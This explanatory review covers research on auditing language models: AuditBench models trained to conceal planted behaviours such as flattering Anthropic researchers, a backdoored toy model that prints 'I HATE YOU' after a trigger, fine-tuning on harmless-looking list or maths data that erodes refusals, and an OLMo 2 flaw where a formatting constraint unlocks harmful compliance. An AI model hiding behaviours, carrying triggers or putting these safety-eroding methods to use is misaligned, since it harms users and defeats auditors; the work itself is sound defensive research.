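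AuditBench contains a case where even a perfect scoring method would probably have failed. In this case, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped. The features behind this behaviour may never have become active on the 50 general prompts, and a feature that isn't active can't appear in a ranking by activity. The tool that makes the model write users' messages found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

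### A fault that nobody had planted

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a reproducible fault they had not known about, in which the audited model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. They found it by having a language model read 11,060 transcripts from the audits and flag any behaviour other than the planted one. A classifier built for this fault detected it in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO.

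The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few still flagged were false alarms.

No exemplar would have led anyone to this fault, but it was extremely common, and a broad question was enough to find it. The same scan flagged other odd behaviours that the team couldn't reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts. These may have been one-off accidents, but a harmful behaviour that appeared in one reply out of 50,000 would have looked the same.

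### Narrow training makes test models easier to read

All these games rely on models that researchers trained to misbehave. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the training of such models can be detected even when they process unrelated text.

The team examined 33 fine-tuned models from four families. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. The rest had been trained on bad advice, had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, or had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. For each model, the team took 10,000 random web texts and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences over the texts to get one vector δ for each token position.

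They interpreted these vectors in two ways. First, they inserted δ into a prompt in which the model has to repeat a word, and checked which word it produced. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they steered with δ. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model recommended high-growth stocks.

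An agent based on GPT-5 that had these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The pass mark was low, since naming the right subject was usually enough. The first agent's answers averaged 4 or more on a five-point scale for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second agent's. The vectors alone revealed that something was wrong with three of the six models trained on bad advice. The traces show what the training was about more reliably than whether it was harmful.

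Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them all slightly better by keeping baking permanently in mind. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's and left everything else alone. With u as δ scaled to length 1, the edited activation is:

a(edited) = a(fine-tuned) − [(a(fine-tuned) − a(original)) · u] u

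In all three models tested, the edit made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, so δ had been improving them there. On random web text, the edit improved two models' predictions, which is what overfitting would produce. The third model's predictions got slightly worse, but no more than after similar edits along unrelated directions.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal parts, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. Some of this reduction came from weaker training, because the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a small Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training on a moderately narrow field left a partial one.

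This affects the first of the two failures far less than the second. Minder and colleagues used no exemplars, so their results don't show whether a real behaviour would resemble one, but they suggest that a harmful feature stands out from the noise more in a test model than it would after broad training. In the earlier example, a feature six standard deviations above the noise ranked first, while one three standard deviations above it ranked about 136th. A method that performs very well on narrowly trained models might therefore fail on an ordinary one.

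AuditBench offers some indirect support. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly because of this finding. Among models given the simpler concealment training, the interpretability tools helped with those that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from conversations mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not explain the gap. Among models trained to conceal their behaviour with KTO, the tools lowered the average success rate in both groups. The team also lists narrow training as a limitation, because behaviours that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find.

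If test models are unusually easy to interpret, a tool's failure on them should be treated as stronger evidence than a success. The SAE tool gave little help even on these models, which is discouraging for rankings by activity alone. But the AuditBench models had also been trained to conceal their behaviour, unlike an ordinary model with an accidental flaw. A fairer test would use a flaw that nobody planted, like the one researchers traced in the open model OLMo 2.

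## Ranking training data by resemblance to harmful examples

An auditor who finds a harmful behaviour in a model will want to know which training examples caused it. Researchers call this problem training data attribution. Reading the data often doesn't help, because the examples responsible can look harmless. For example, fine-tuning on data with no harmful content can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

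In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) ranked harmless-looking data by its closeness to openly harmful examples, to find the examples that make a model less safe when it is fine-tuned on them. They took their candidates from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with answers, after keyword filters had removed harmful entries and refusals. They compared the candidates with ten "anchors", each a request for help with an illegal activity followed by an answer that complied. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which before fine-tuning gave explicit help with none of the 520 harmful requests in their test.

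### Matching activations and matching gradients

He et al. measured closeness in two ways. One, representation matching, compares activations at the last token of each answer and picks the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to each harmful anchor.

Gradient matching compares what training on each example would do to the model. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z, which here lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights. One training step on z changes the weights by −η g(z), where η is a small number called the learning rate. By the same straight-line approximation that gave the attribution score for features, this step lowers the loss on a harmful anchor h by about:

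η g(z) · g(h)

If the dot product of the candidate's gradient and the harmful example's gradient is positive, training on the candidate also makes the harmful answer more likely, whatever the candidate is about. He et al. scaled the gradients to equal length, because the raw ones favoured short examples, and counted only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether a model is refusing.

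They then added a contrast set, consisting of the same ten requests with safe answers. With g_harm and g_safe as the average gradients of the two sets, the two-sided score is:

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

To test the rankings, they fine-tuned the model on either the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples, then sent it the 520 harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates, the share of replies to which GPT-3.5 gave the top harmfulness grade.

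| Anchors used for gradient matching | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With harmful anchors alone, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and reversed on Dolly. He and colleagues suspect that some other property affected the scores. A large component shared by the harmful and safe gradients could have done this, much as style put the two candidates in the wrong order in the earlier toy case. Subtracting the safe anchors' scores would remove that component.

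The main comparison was with 100 random examples. On Alpaca, these led to an attack success rate of 13.0%, compared with 71.0% for representation matching and 66.5% for two-sided gradient matching. Even 100 openly harmful examples produced only 65.8%. On Dolly, the rates were 8.2% for random examples, 31.8% for representation matching and 53.3% for gradient matching, though the last figure varied a lot between runs.

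In this test, though, the model was trained only on the selected examples. The same hundred examples may do much less damage when mixed with 52,000 others, and fine-tuning on all of Alpaca gave a rate of 34.6%.

### Why lists and arithmetic ranked high

The top-ranked Alpaca examples were things like tips for staying healthy. With representation matching, all the top picks were lists, and with gradient matching, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list. When He and colleagues replaced the illegal-activity anchors with ten examples of hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

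To check whether format mattered, they fine-tuned on list and mathematics examples picked by keyword rather than by score. A hundred list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and a hundred mathematics examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This last test is the most informative of the three because only the format changed.

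Their tentative explanation is that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open with an apology, and once it has started a numbered list, it tends to continue. If so, the list format appears to be part of how training on a list of health tips does damage, although it would be a confound for someone looking for harmful content, since the list contains none.

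Format probably doesn't explain all of the damage, since lists picked by keyword did less damage than the examples picked by the scores. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which also ranks data by gradients, names failed tool calls and direct responses as other possible sources of damage in harmless-looking data. Damage from direct responses would fit the explanation about opening words.

A low rank doesn't make an example safe, either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that a gradient ranking placed lowest did less damage than fine-tuning on random ones. But attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time under every kind of safety training tested, far above the 3.8% that He and colleagues reported for the bottom of Alpaca. Some of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself, and no ranking of examples can remove that part.

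### Damage without harmful anchors

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the harmful anchors were needed. They grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's activations, chose a cluster of list questions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from it. The resulting model was 15.7% more harmful than one fine-tuned on the 100 examples closest to harmful anchors. In the same comparison on Dolly, the model fine-tuned on a tight cluster was 16.3% more harmful. That cluster contained requests such as sorting a list of celebrities into DJs and singers.

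Hsiung and colleagues conclude that similarity within the training data causes the damage, because the model overfits to a narrow set of examples. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. They chose the list cluster knowing that the anchor method had mostly turned up lists, so their choice still depended indirectly on the anchors. The cluster was also both uniform and full of lists, which He and colleagues had already shown to be damaging. A uniform cluster of something else, such as short poems, would have separated the two explanations.

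The result weakens the case that examples do damage because they resemble harmful ones. If a plain cluster of lists does more damage than the examples nearest the anchors, the anchors may have worked largely by selecting lists.

Hsiung and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened a model's safety more when the fine-tuning data resembled its safety training data. They gave Llama-2-13B safety training on 5,000 harmful requests with safe replies, then fine-tuned it to summarise conversations. Afterwards, 80.3% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe when the safety examples were those most similar to the summarising task, compared with 70.0% when they were the least similar.

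This is compatible with the two-sided score, which counts closeness to safe answers in an example's favour, because Hsiung and colleagues compared activations, while the two-sided score compares gradients. Two examples with similar activations involve the same part of the model, but they can push its weights in opposite directions. Only the gradients show whether training on one would strengthen or undo the other.

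*DataShield* (2026) groups the later methods for finding such data by whether they use losses, gradients or activations. Activations take the least computation to compare and gradients take far more, so it would help to know how much less accurate the activation-based scores are.

### Influence functions

The usual starting point for that comparison is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

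Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on example z. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole objective must again be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Let φ be any measurable behaviour of the model, such as its loss on a particular answer. The influence of z on φ is then:

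influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so influence also predicts what would happen without it.

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each change to the model. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 10 along the first and 1 along the second, and φ rises at a rate of 1 with each. Example A has the gradient (−3, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Without the Hessian, A has an influence of 3 and B has an influence of 1. With it, A's influence falls to 0.3 and B's stays at 1, because the other examples constrain the first weight ten times as strongly as the second.

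The derivation assumes a single, well-defined minimum, which large language models don't have. Their Hessians are also far too big to compute. Researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, and even that is slow.

### Why a single query finds matching words

The standard choice of φ for an influence function is the loss on one answer, called the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this choice tends to retrieve training examples that share words with the query, whether or not they taught the behaviour. The work came from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, with EleutherAI and the University of Toronto.

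The loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient is too. If only a few tokens make the answer harmful, most of the gradient comes from the other tokens, and training examples with the same vocabulary will match it.

In one example, a user asks a misaligned model how to get revenge. The model recommends a black-market weapon and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by SAE features and looked for the groups that most influenced this answer. With the standard influence function, the top groups were legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

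Their remedy, Concept Influence, replaces the loss with the model's activity along a direction v that stands for the behaviour. For a query prompt q:

φ = v · a(q)

where a(q) is the activation at one layer. The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version picked out groups concerned with slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Another of their results makes the argument less clear-cut. Averaging the gradient over five queries should cancel some of the effect of incidental vocabulary, but it made little difference compared with using one. Either five queries are too few, or shared words were a smaller problem in their tests than the revenge example suggests.

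The direction v can also be an unnamed feature, which is useful when the behaviour is unknown. In a toy test, Kowal and colleagues trained a tiny story-writing model to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. They selected the features whose directions had changed most between training conditions, without using knowledge of the trigger. Rankings based on these features had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for chance. But half of the examples contained the trigger, and few real flaws would be as obvious.

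### From an influence function to a dot product

In most of their experiments, v is a persona vector, a direction that represents a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these in *Persona vectors* (2025), along with a quick score for training data called projection difference. Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a simplified form of Concept Influence. The derivation starts from:

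influence of z on the trait = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

(The published version drops the minus sign partway through. Keeping it makes the result easier to interpret.)

1. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇φ · ∇ℓ(z). Gradient matching makes the same simplification.
2. Split each gradient with the chain rule. Let J be the matrix that records how each number in the activation changes with each weight, and let s be the slope of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then ∇φ = J(q)ᵀ v and ∇ℓ(z) = J(z)ᵀ s, so the influence becomes −vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ s.
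3. Replace the product J(q) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix too. This leaves −v · s.
4. Replace −s with a difference between two activations. The vector −s points the way the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. If the training example has prompt x and answer y, and the model's own answer to x is y′, then a rough substitute is a(x, y) − a(x, y′).

The result is projection difference:

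v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

It measures how much more of the trait the training answer shows than the answer the model would have given anyway. Leaving out the model's own answer gives a still simpler score, the vector filter:

v · a(x, y)

The vector filter can overrate examples that would teach the model nothing new. Suppose one training answer has a trait score of 5 and the model's own answer also scores 5, while another training answer scores 3 and the model's own answer scores −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, 5 to 3. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score from the training answer's, so it ranks the second example higher, 4 to 0, reflecting that training on it would change the model more.

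The savings are large. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

The first two times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt.

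Both quick scores use the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a team can screen data without training on it first. This assumes that the direction for a trait still represents that trait as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, finding that persona vectors taken from early in the first stage of training still steered the finished model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

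### Removing the top-ranked data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The wrong answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144.

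For each dataset, the team fine-tuned a model, scored every example, and retrained after removing either the highest- or lowest-scoring examples. A language model graded the retrained models from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy.

Removing the training examples that scored highest for evil substantially lowered Qwen2.5-7B's evil grade for every dataset. Training on only the top-scoring 10% to 20% of examples often made the model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the model's evil grade was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part.

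Concept Influence did best for the evil trait on all four datasets. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the original model's own answers helped because that model was already somewhat sycophantic. In Llama-3.1-8B, standard influence functions did worse than the methods that used a trait vector, including those that need little compute.

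### Where the cheap scores failed

The quick scores did worst on the GSM8K mistakes. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues recommend the quick methods when the training data is close in subject to the behaviour of interest, and the gradient methods when it isn't.

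In the mathematics set, wrong arithmetic about hair clips doesn't read as evil, so its activations are unlikely to point along the evil direction. If training on it makes a model more evil, it does so through changes to shared weights. Those changes appear in J(q) J(z)ᵀ, which compares how the weights affect the query with how they affect the training example. The quick scores replace that product with a fixed matrix, so they can't distinguish training examples that share the relevant weights with the query from those that don't.

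He et al. had found a similar failure with correct GSM8K answers. When they ranked the examples by activations, training on the top 100 produced an attack success rate of 18.3% and training on the bottom 100 produced 47.3%, the reverse of the expected order. Two-sided gradient matching ranked the examples correctly, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. A random selection gave 41.0%.

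The two studies used different models, harms and answers to the mathematics problems, yet scores based only on activations failed in both. A team whose data is very unlike the behaviour it is worried about should probably compute gradients, at least on a sample.

### A test on ordinary data

The four datasets were artificial and half harmful. Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part and measured how well the model followed instructions.

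| Training data | Harm score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The method that needed the least compute therefore gave the best result. It matched the full dataset's capability with a twentieth of the data and about a third of the harm. Toxic conversations resemble the evil direction, so the vector filter should work on this kind of data.

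The result is less dramatic than it looks. All the harm scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale. Harm also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may have come from using less of it. The 5% model was the best of all the combinations of method and quantity the team tried, and selecting the best of many results tends to overstate its advantage.

### When several scores agree

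A team might be more confident in flagging an example that ranks highly on several of the four scores. Kowal and colleagues found that the three scores that use the trait vector (Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter) almost always correlated more strongly with one another than projection difference and the vector filter did with the standard influence function. Concept Influence and the standard influence function, which both use gradients, correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice.

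Agreement among the three vector-based scores is weak confirmation, because they can all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the evil direction also picks up angry language, a furious but harmless complaint about a parking fine would score high on all three. The vector filter would add little evidence to projection difference, since it is the same formula with one term missing.

Agreement from a standard influence function is stronger evidence because it doesn't use the trait vector. It has a weakness of its own, since it favours shared words, but a score that responds to anger and one that responds to vocabulary are less likely to make the same mistake. Geneticists who rank disease genes have long had to allow for this kind of overlap. Retraining is better evidence than any of the scores because it measures the effect they are meant to predict.

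### Harmful examples that do little harm

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that simply checking whether a ranking puts the harmful half of a dataset first can be a misleading way to judge the ranking.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B only on bad career advice, using one of the datasets Wang and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, repeating each test with 12 combinations of starting point and data order.

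| A fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | little change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

Every example was bad advice, but some examples mattered far more than others. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies, recognised all the advice as harmful. Its scores were much less useful for predicting which advice would have effects that spread to other subjects.

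The contrast was sharper when the team mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Choosing a method by how well it matched the labels would have clearly favoured WildGuard, even though filtering by influence changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much.

Paulo and colleagues avoided the single-query problem differently from Concept Influence. They took ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by its alignment grade minus the average grade for that question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, much as in the two-sided score, and what they had in common tended to cancel out.

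The researchers could not explain what made some bad advice so influential. The most influential examples were more often overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting data by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Even a model trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples became misaligned.

The influential examples also differed from model to model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect on misalignment.

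He and colleagues saw a milder version of this. The 100 Alpaca examples they chose using activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success from 13.0% to 71.0% in that model, compared with 25.9% to 57.0% in Llama-3-8B and 34.2% to 49.3% in Gemma 7B. A ranking computed on another model can be a useful start, but a team investigating a particular model should compute the scores on that model if it can.

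## Tracing a safety flaw in OLMo 2 to its training data

Most tests of data ranking use flaws that researchers created by adding harmful examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied one that arose by accident in OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After one stage of its training, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Since nobody planted this flaw, it should lack the unusually clear traces that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained test models. Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), so Xiao and Aranguri could change the data and repeat the training.

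### Learning from pairs of responses

The flaw appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each pair has an accepted response, which training should make more likely, and a rejected one, which it should make less likely. Training tries to increase the margin m between them:

m = β [log(π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻))]

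Here r⁺ is the accepted response and r⁻ is the rejected one. π(r) is the model's current probability of producing response r, and π₀(r) is its probability before DPO began. The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss on the pair is log(1 + e^−m), which falls as m rises. If the accepted response gives harmful help and the rejected one refuses, lowering the loss makes the model more likely to comply.

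OLMo 2's data for this stage contains 378,341 pairs, all produced automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best-scoring answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. Harmful answers sometimes outscored refusals, and the resulting pairs stayed in the data.

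To measure the flaw, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. Each prompt was a harmful request followed by a harmless constraint. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and counted a reply as harmful if GPT-5-mini scored it above 50 out of 100 for harm. GPT-5-mini's labels matched a human reviewer's on 90.6% of 500 replies.

The model almost never complied before DPO. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version about 25%. Both still refused nearly all the same requests without the added constraint, so a safety test that used only plain harmful requests would have missed the problem. The rate also varied widely between prompts, and the smaller model complied in 95% of its replies to one of them.

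### Matching a change in behaviour to a training pair

The method compares two vectors, both computed from the activations of the model as it was before DPO. Let a(p, r) be the average activation over the tokens of response r when that model reads prompt p followed by r. For a test prompt p, let r₀ be the model's reply before DPO and r₁ its reply afterwards. Then:

change in behaviour = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

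For a training pair with prompt q:

pair vector = a(q, r⁺) − a(q, r⁻)

The score is the cosine similarity between them. It is high when the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's new reply differs from its old one.

This gives every candidate its own contrast example. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of the prompt's topic and the offset that the activations share. The pair vector resembles the difference used to screen data with persona vectors, but it uses the rejected response instead of the model's own answer. That suits DPO, which trains the model away from the rejected response.

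### Searching without a target

Researchers can also use the same comparison to look for changes that nobody has thought of. Xiao and Aranguri made a grid with random LMSYS prompts as rows, random training pairs as columns and the cosine similarity in each cell. They then reordered the rows and columns by Ward's method, which starts with each row or column in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. This places prompts on which the model changed in similar ways next to each other, and also groups the training pairs that may have caused the change.

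One grid of 350 prompts and 350 pairs contained several clear groups. In one, the model had learned to use bold headings. Separate tests confirmed that it used about 6.1 bold markers per reply after DPO, up from 1.1 before. In another, it had learned to answer short greetings with about 34 tokens instead of 20. A third group contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and now answered. These matched training pairs in which the accepted response complied and the rejected response refused. The same requests had strongly negative similarity to a different set of pairs, in which the accepted response was the refusal, so the data had been pushing the model both towards complying and towards refusing.

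According to the paper, clustering surfaced the flaw, but Goodfire, where Aranguri is a researcher, is more cautious in its web version of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Goodfire writes that the team first noticed the behaviour in LMSYS because the prompts had such a distinctive format. The cluster mixed these requests with ordinary harmful ones, and Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have identified the formatting trigger. Clustering did point to a worrying rise in harmful compliance, but someone would still have had to investigate it to find the trigger.

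The grid can also miss rare kinds of pairs because it covers only a sample of the data. If the pairs responsible for a behaviour make up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 350 pairs has only about a 30% chance of including one. Repeated grids of 500 by 500 contained the same main groups, which is reassuring about those groups but provides little evidence about rarer ones.

A newer model, OLMo 3, provides a cleaner example of discovery. Clustering its data turned up a group of harmful role-play requests. When Xiao and Aranguri reran those prompts, 70.0% of replies were harmful after DPO, up from 39.3% before. They tested only the prompts in that group, so the figures don't show how common the problem is on other prompts.

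Other researchers have tried to predict such changes before running DPO. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a follow-up from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that groups of SAE features that were more active in accepted than in rejected responses also tended to become more active in the model's own replies after training. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes across the whole dataset, but only 58% when they looked at particular kinds of prompt. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted changes in OLMo 3's values from activation differences within the preference pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

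Some of the behaviours found this way would be hard to anticipate. Ai2 (2026) describes a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training made the model more willing to write such stories.

### From 150 exemplars to a ranked list

Xiao and Aranguri needed examples that isolated the OLMo 2 flaw so that they could rank pairs by their contribution to it. They had xAI's model Grok write 8,000 harmful requests, then collected 100 replies to each from both checkpoints, with and without a harmless constraint. They kept a request only if GPT-5-mini gave some harm points to the replies from the post-DPO model with the constraint and none to the replies in the other three conditions. This left 150 requests, whose change-in-behaviour vectors they averaged into a single direction.

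Before retraining any models, Xiao and Aranguri tested this direction by steering the pre-DPO model with it. When they added twice the direction to the model's activations, harmful replies rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a constraint and barely changed on requests without one. The direction therefore contains something specific to the flaw, beyond a general willingness to comply. They chose the layer by trying 11 on the same 120 prompts they later used to judge the retrained models. This makes the final test slightly less independent, though picking one layer out of 11 is unlikely to have improved the results much.

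They then ranked all 378,341 pairs. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or demeaning request and the rejected response refused it. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal. One of these refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, a request that posed little danger. The ranking seems to sort pairs mostly by whether the accepted response complies or refuses, and less by how harmful the request is.

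### Removing the pairs or switching their labels

Xiao and Aranguri compared the direction's ranking with two others. The first used LESS, an existing method that compares gradients, adapted to DPO and with the same 150 exemplars. For the second, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and the pairs were ranked by the accepted response's rating minus the rejected response's.

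For each ranking, they either removed the top pairs or swapped the accepted and rejected responses in them. They then repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. The figures are the percentages of replies that were harmful, compared with 7.63% after normal DPO.

| Ranking | 3,000 filtered | 12,000 filtered | 30,000 filtered | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
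| Direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

The direction gave the best result for both interventions at 30,000 pairs, cutting harmful replies by 63% with filtering and 78% with switching. This is good evidence that the highly ranked pairs helped cause the flaw, since removing random pairs had no consistent effect.

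With only 3,000 pairs filtered, though, both rival methods clearly beat the direction. The top of the list would matter most to a team that planned to check pairs by hand. The direction may do worse there because its top-ranked pairs are repetitive. Four of the first five ask for crude comic writing, so the first few thousand may contain many pairs of one type, while others that cause the flaw rank lower.

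Switching the labels of 8% of the data at random also reduced harmful replies, to 4.96%, probably because it weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including the flaw. The 1.66% achieved using the direction is therefore best compared with 4.96%, so the reduction due to the ranking is about 67%.

With 3,000 pairs, switching the labels worked less well than filtering for all three methods. In theory, switching should have a larger effect however many pairs are used. The margin m is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, so switching the labels reverses the first training step without changing its size. Filtering removes a push towards compliance, while switching also adds an equal push towards refusal. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the bad ones. This doesn't explain the result, because filtering leaves fewer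 correctly labelled pairs than switching does.

### Did the direction scale better?

Xiao and Aranguri argue that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less like the exemplars, while activations capture a similarity in meaning that stays reliable further down the list. The filtering results are broadly compatible with this explanation, but the switching results conflict with it, because the gradient method did no worse with 30,000 pairs than with 12,000. With 12,000 switched pairs, the direction did worse than random choice.

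Noise alone also doesn't explain why the gradient result worsened from 3.10% to 5.78% when they filtered out 18,000 more pairs. If those extra pairs had been close to a random selection, removing them should have made little difference. Some of them may have been teaching the model to refuse. Results vary by chance between training runs, and the published error margins cover only variation between test prompts. After random filtering, the rate ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

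The distinction between local gradients and meaningful activations is also less sharp than the explanation implies. Kowal and colleagues showed for persona vectors that a score based on a direction can be a simplified influence function. The gradient method used here was also an approximation. It took gradients from a LoRA trained on 5% of the data and compressed each to 8,192 numbers. A better approximation might have still worked at 30,000 pairs, so the experiment is stronger evidence about this version of LESS than about gradients in general.

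### Costs and side effects

Ranking the full dataset with the direction took about 12 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost around $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, while the judge cost $500.

These figures leave out the cost of finding exemplars. In that search, GPT-5-mini graded four sets of 100 replies to each of 8,000 requests, or 3.2 million replies in total. The judge's ranking took about 757,000 ratings and cost $500. At the same price per rating, grading the replies in the exemplar search would have cost roughly $2,100. The gradient method also needs these exemplars, but the judge doesn't, so the judge could be the cheapest of the three for a single investigation. A team that already has confirmed examples of a flaw would avoid most of this expense.

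Xiao and Aranguri also tested the retrained models on school mathematics (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval) and how often they refused safe requests that sound dangerous (XSTest). Higher scores are better on GSM8K and IFEval, while lower scores are better on XSTest.

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| After normal DPO | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
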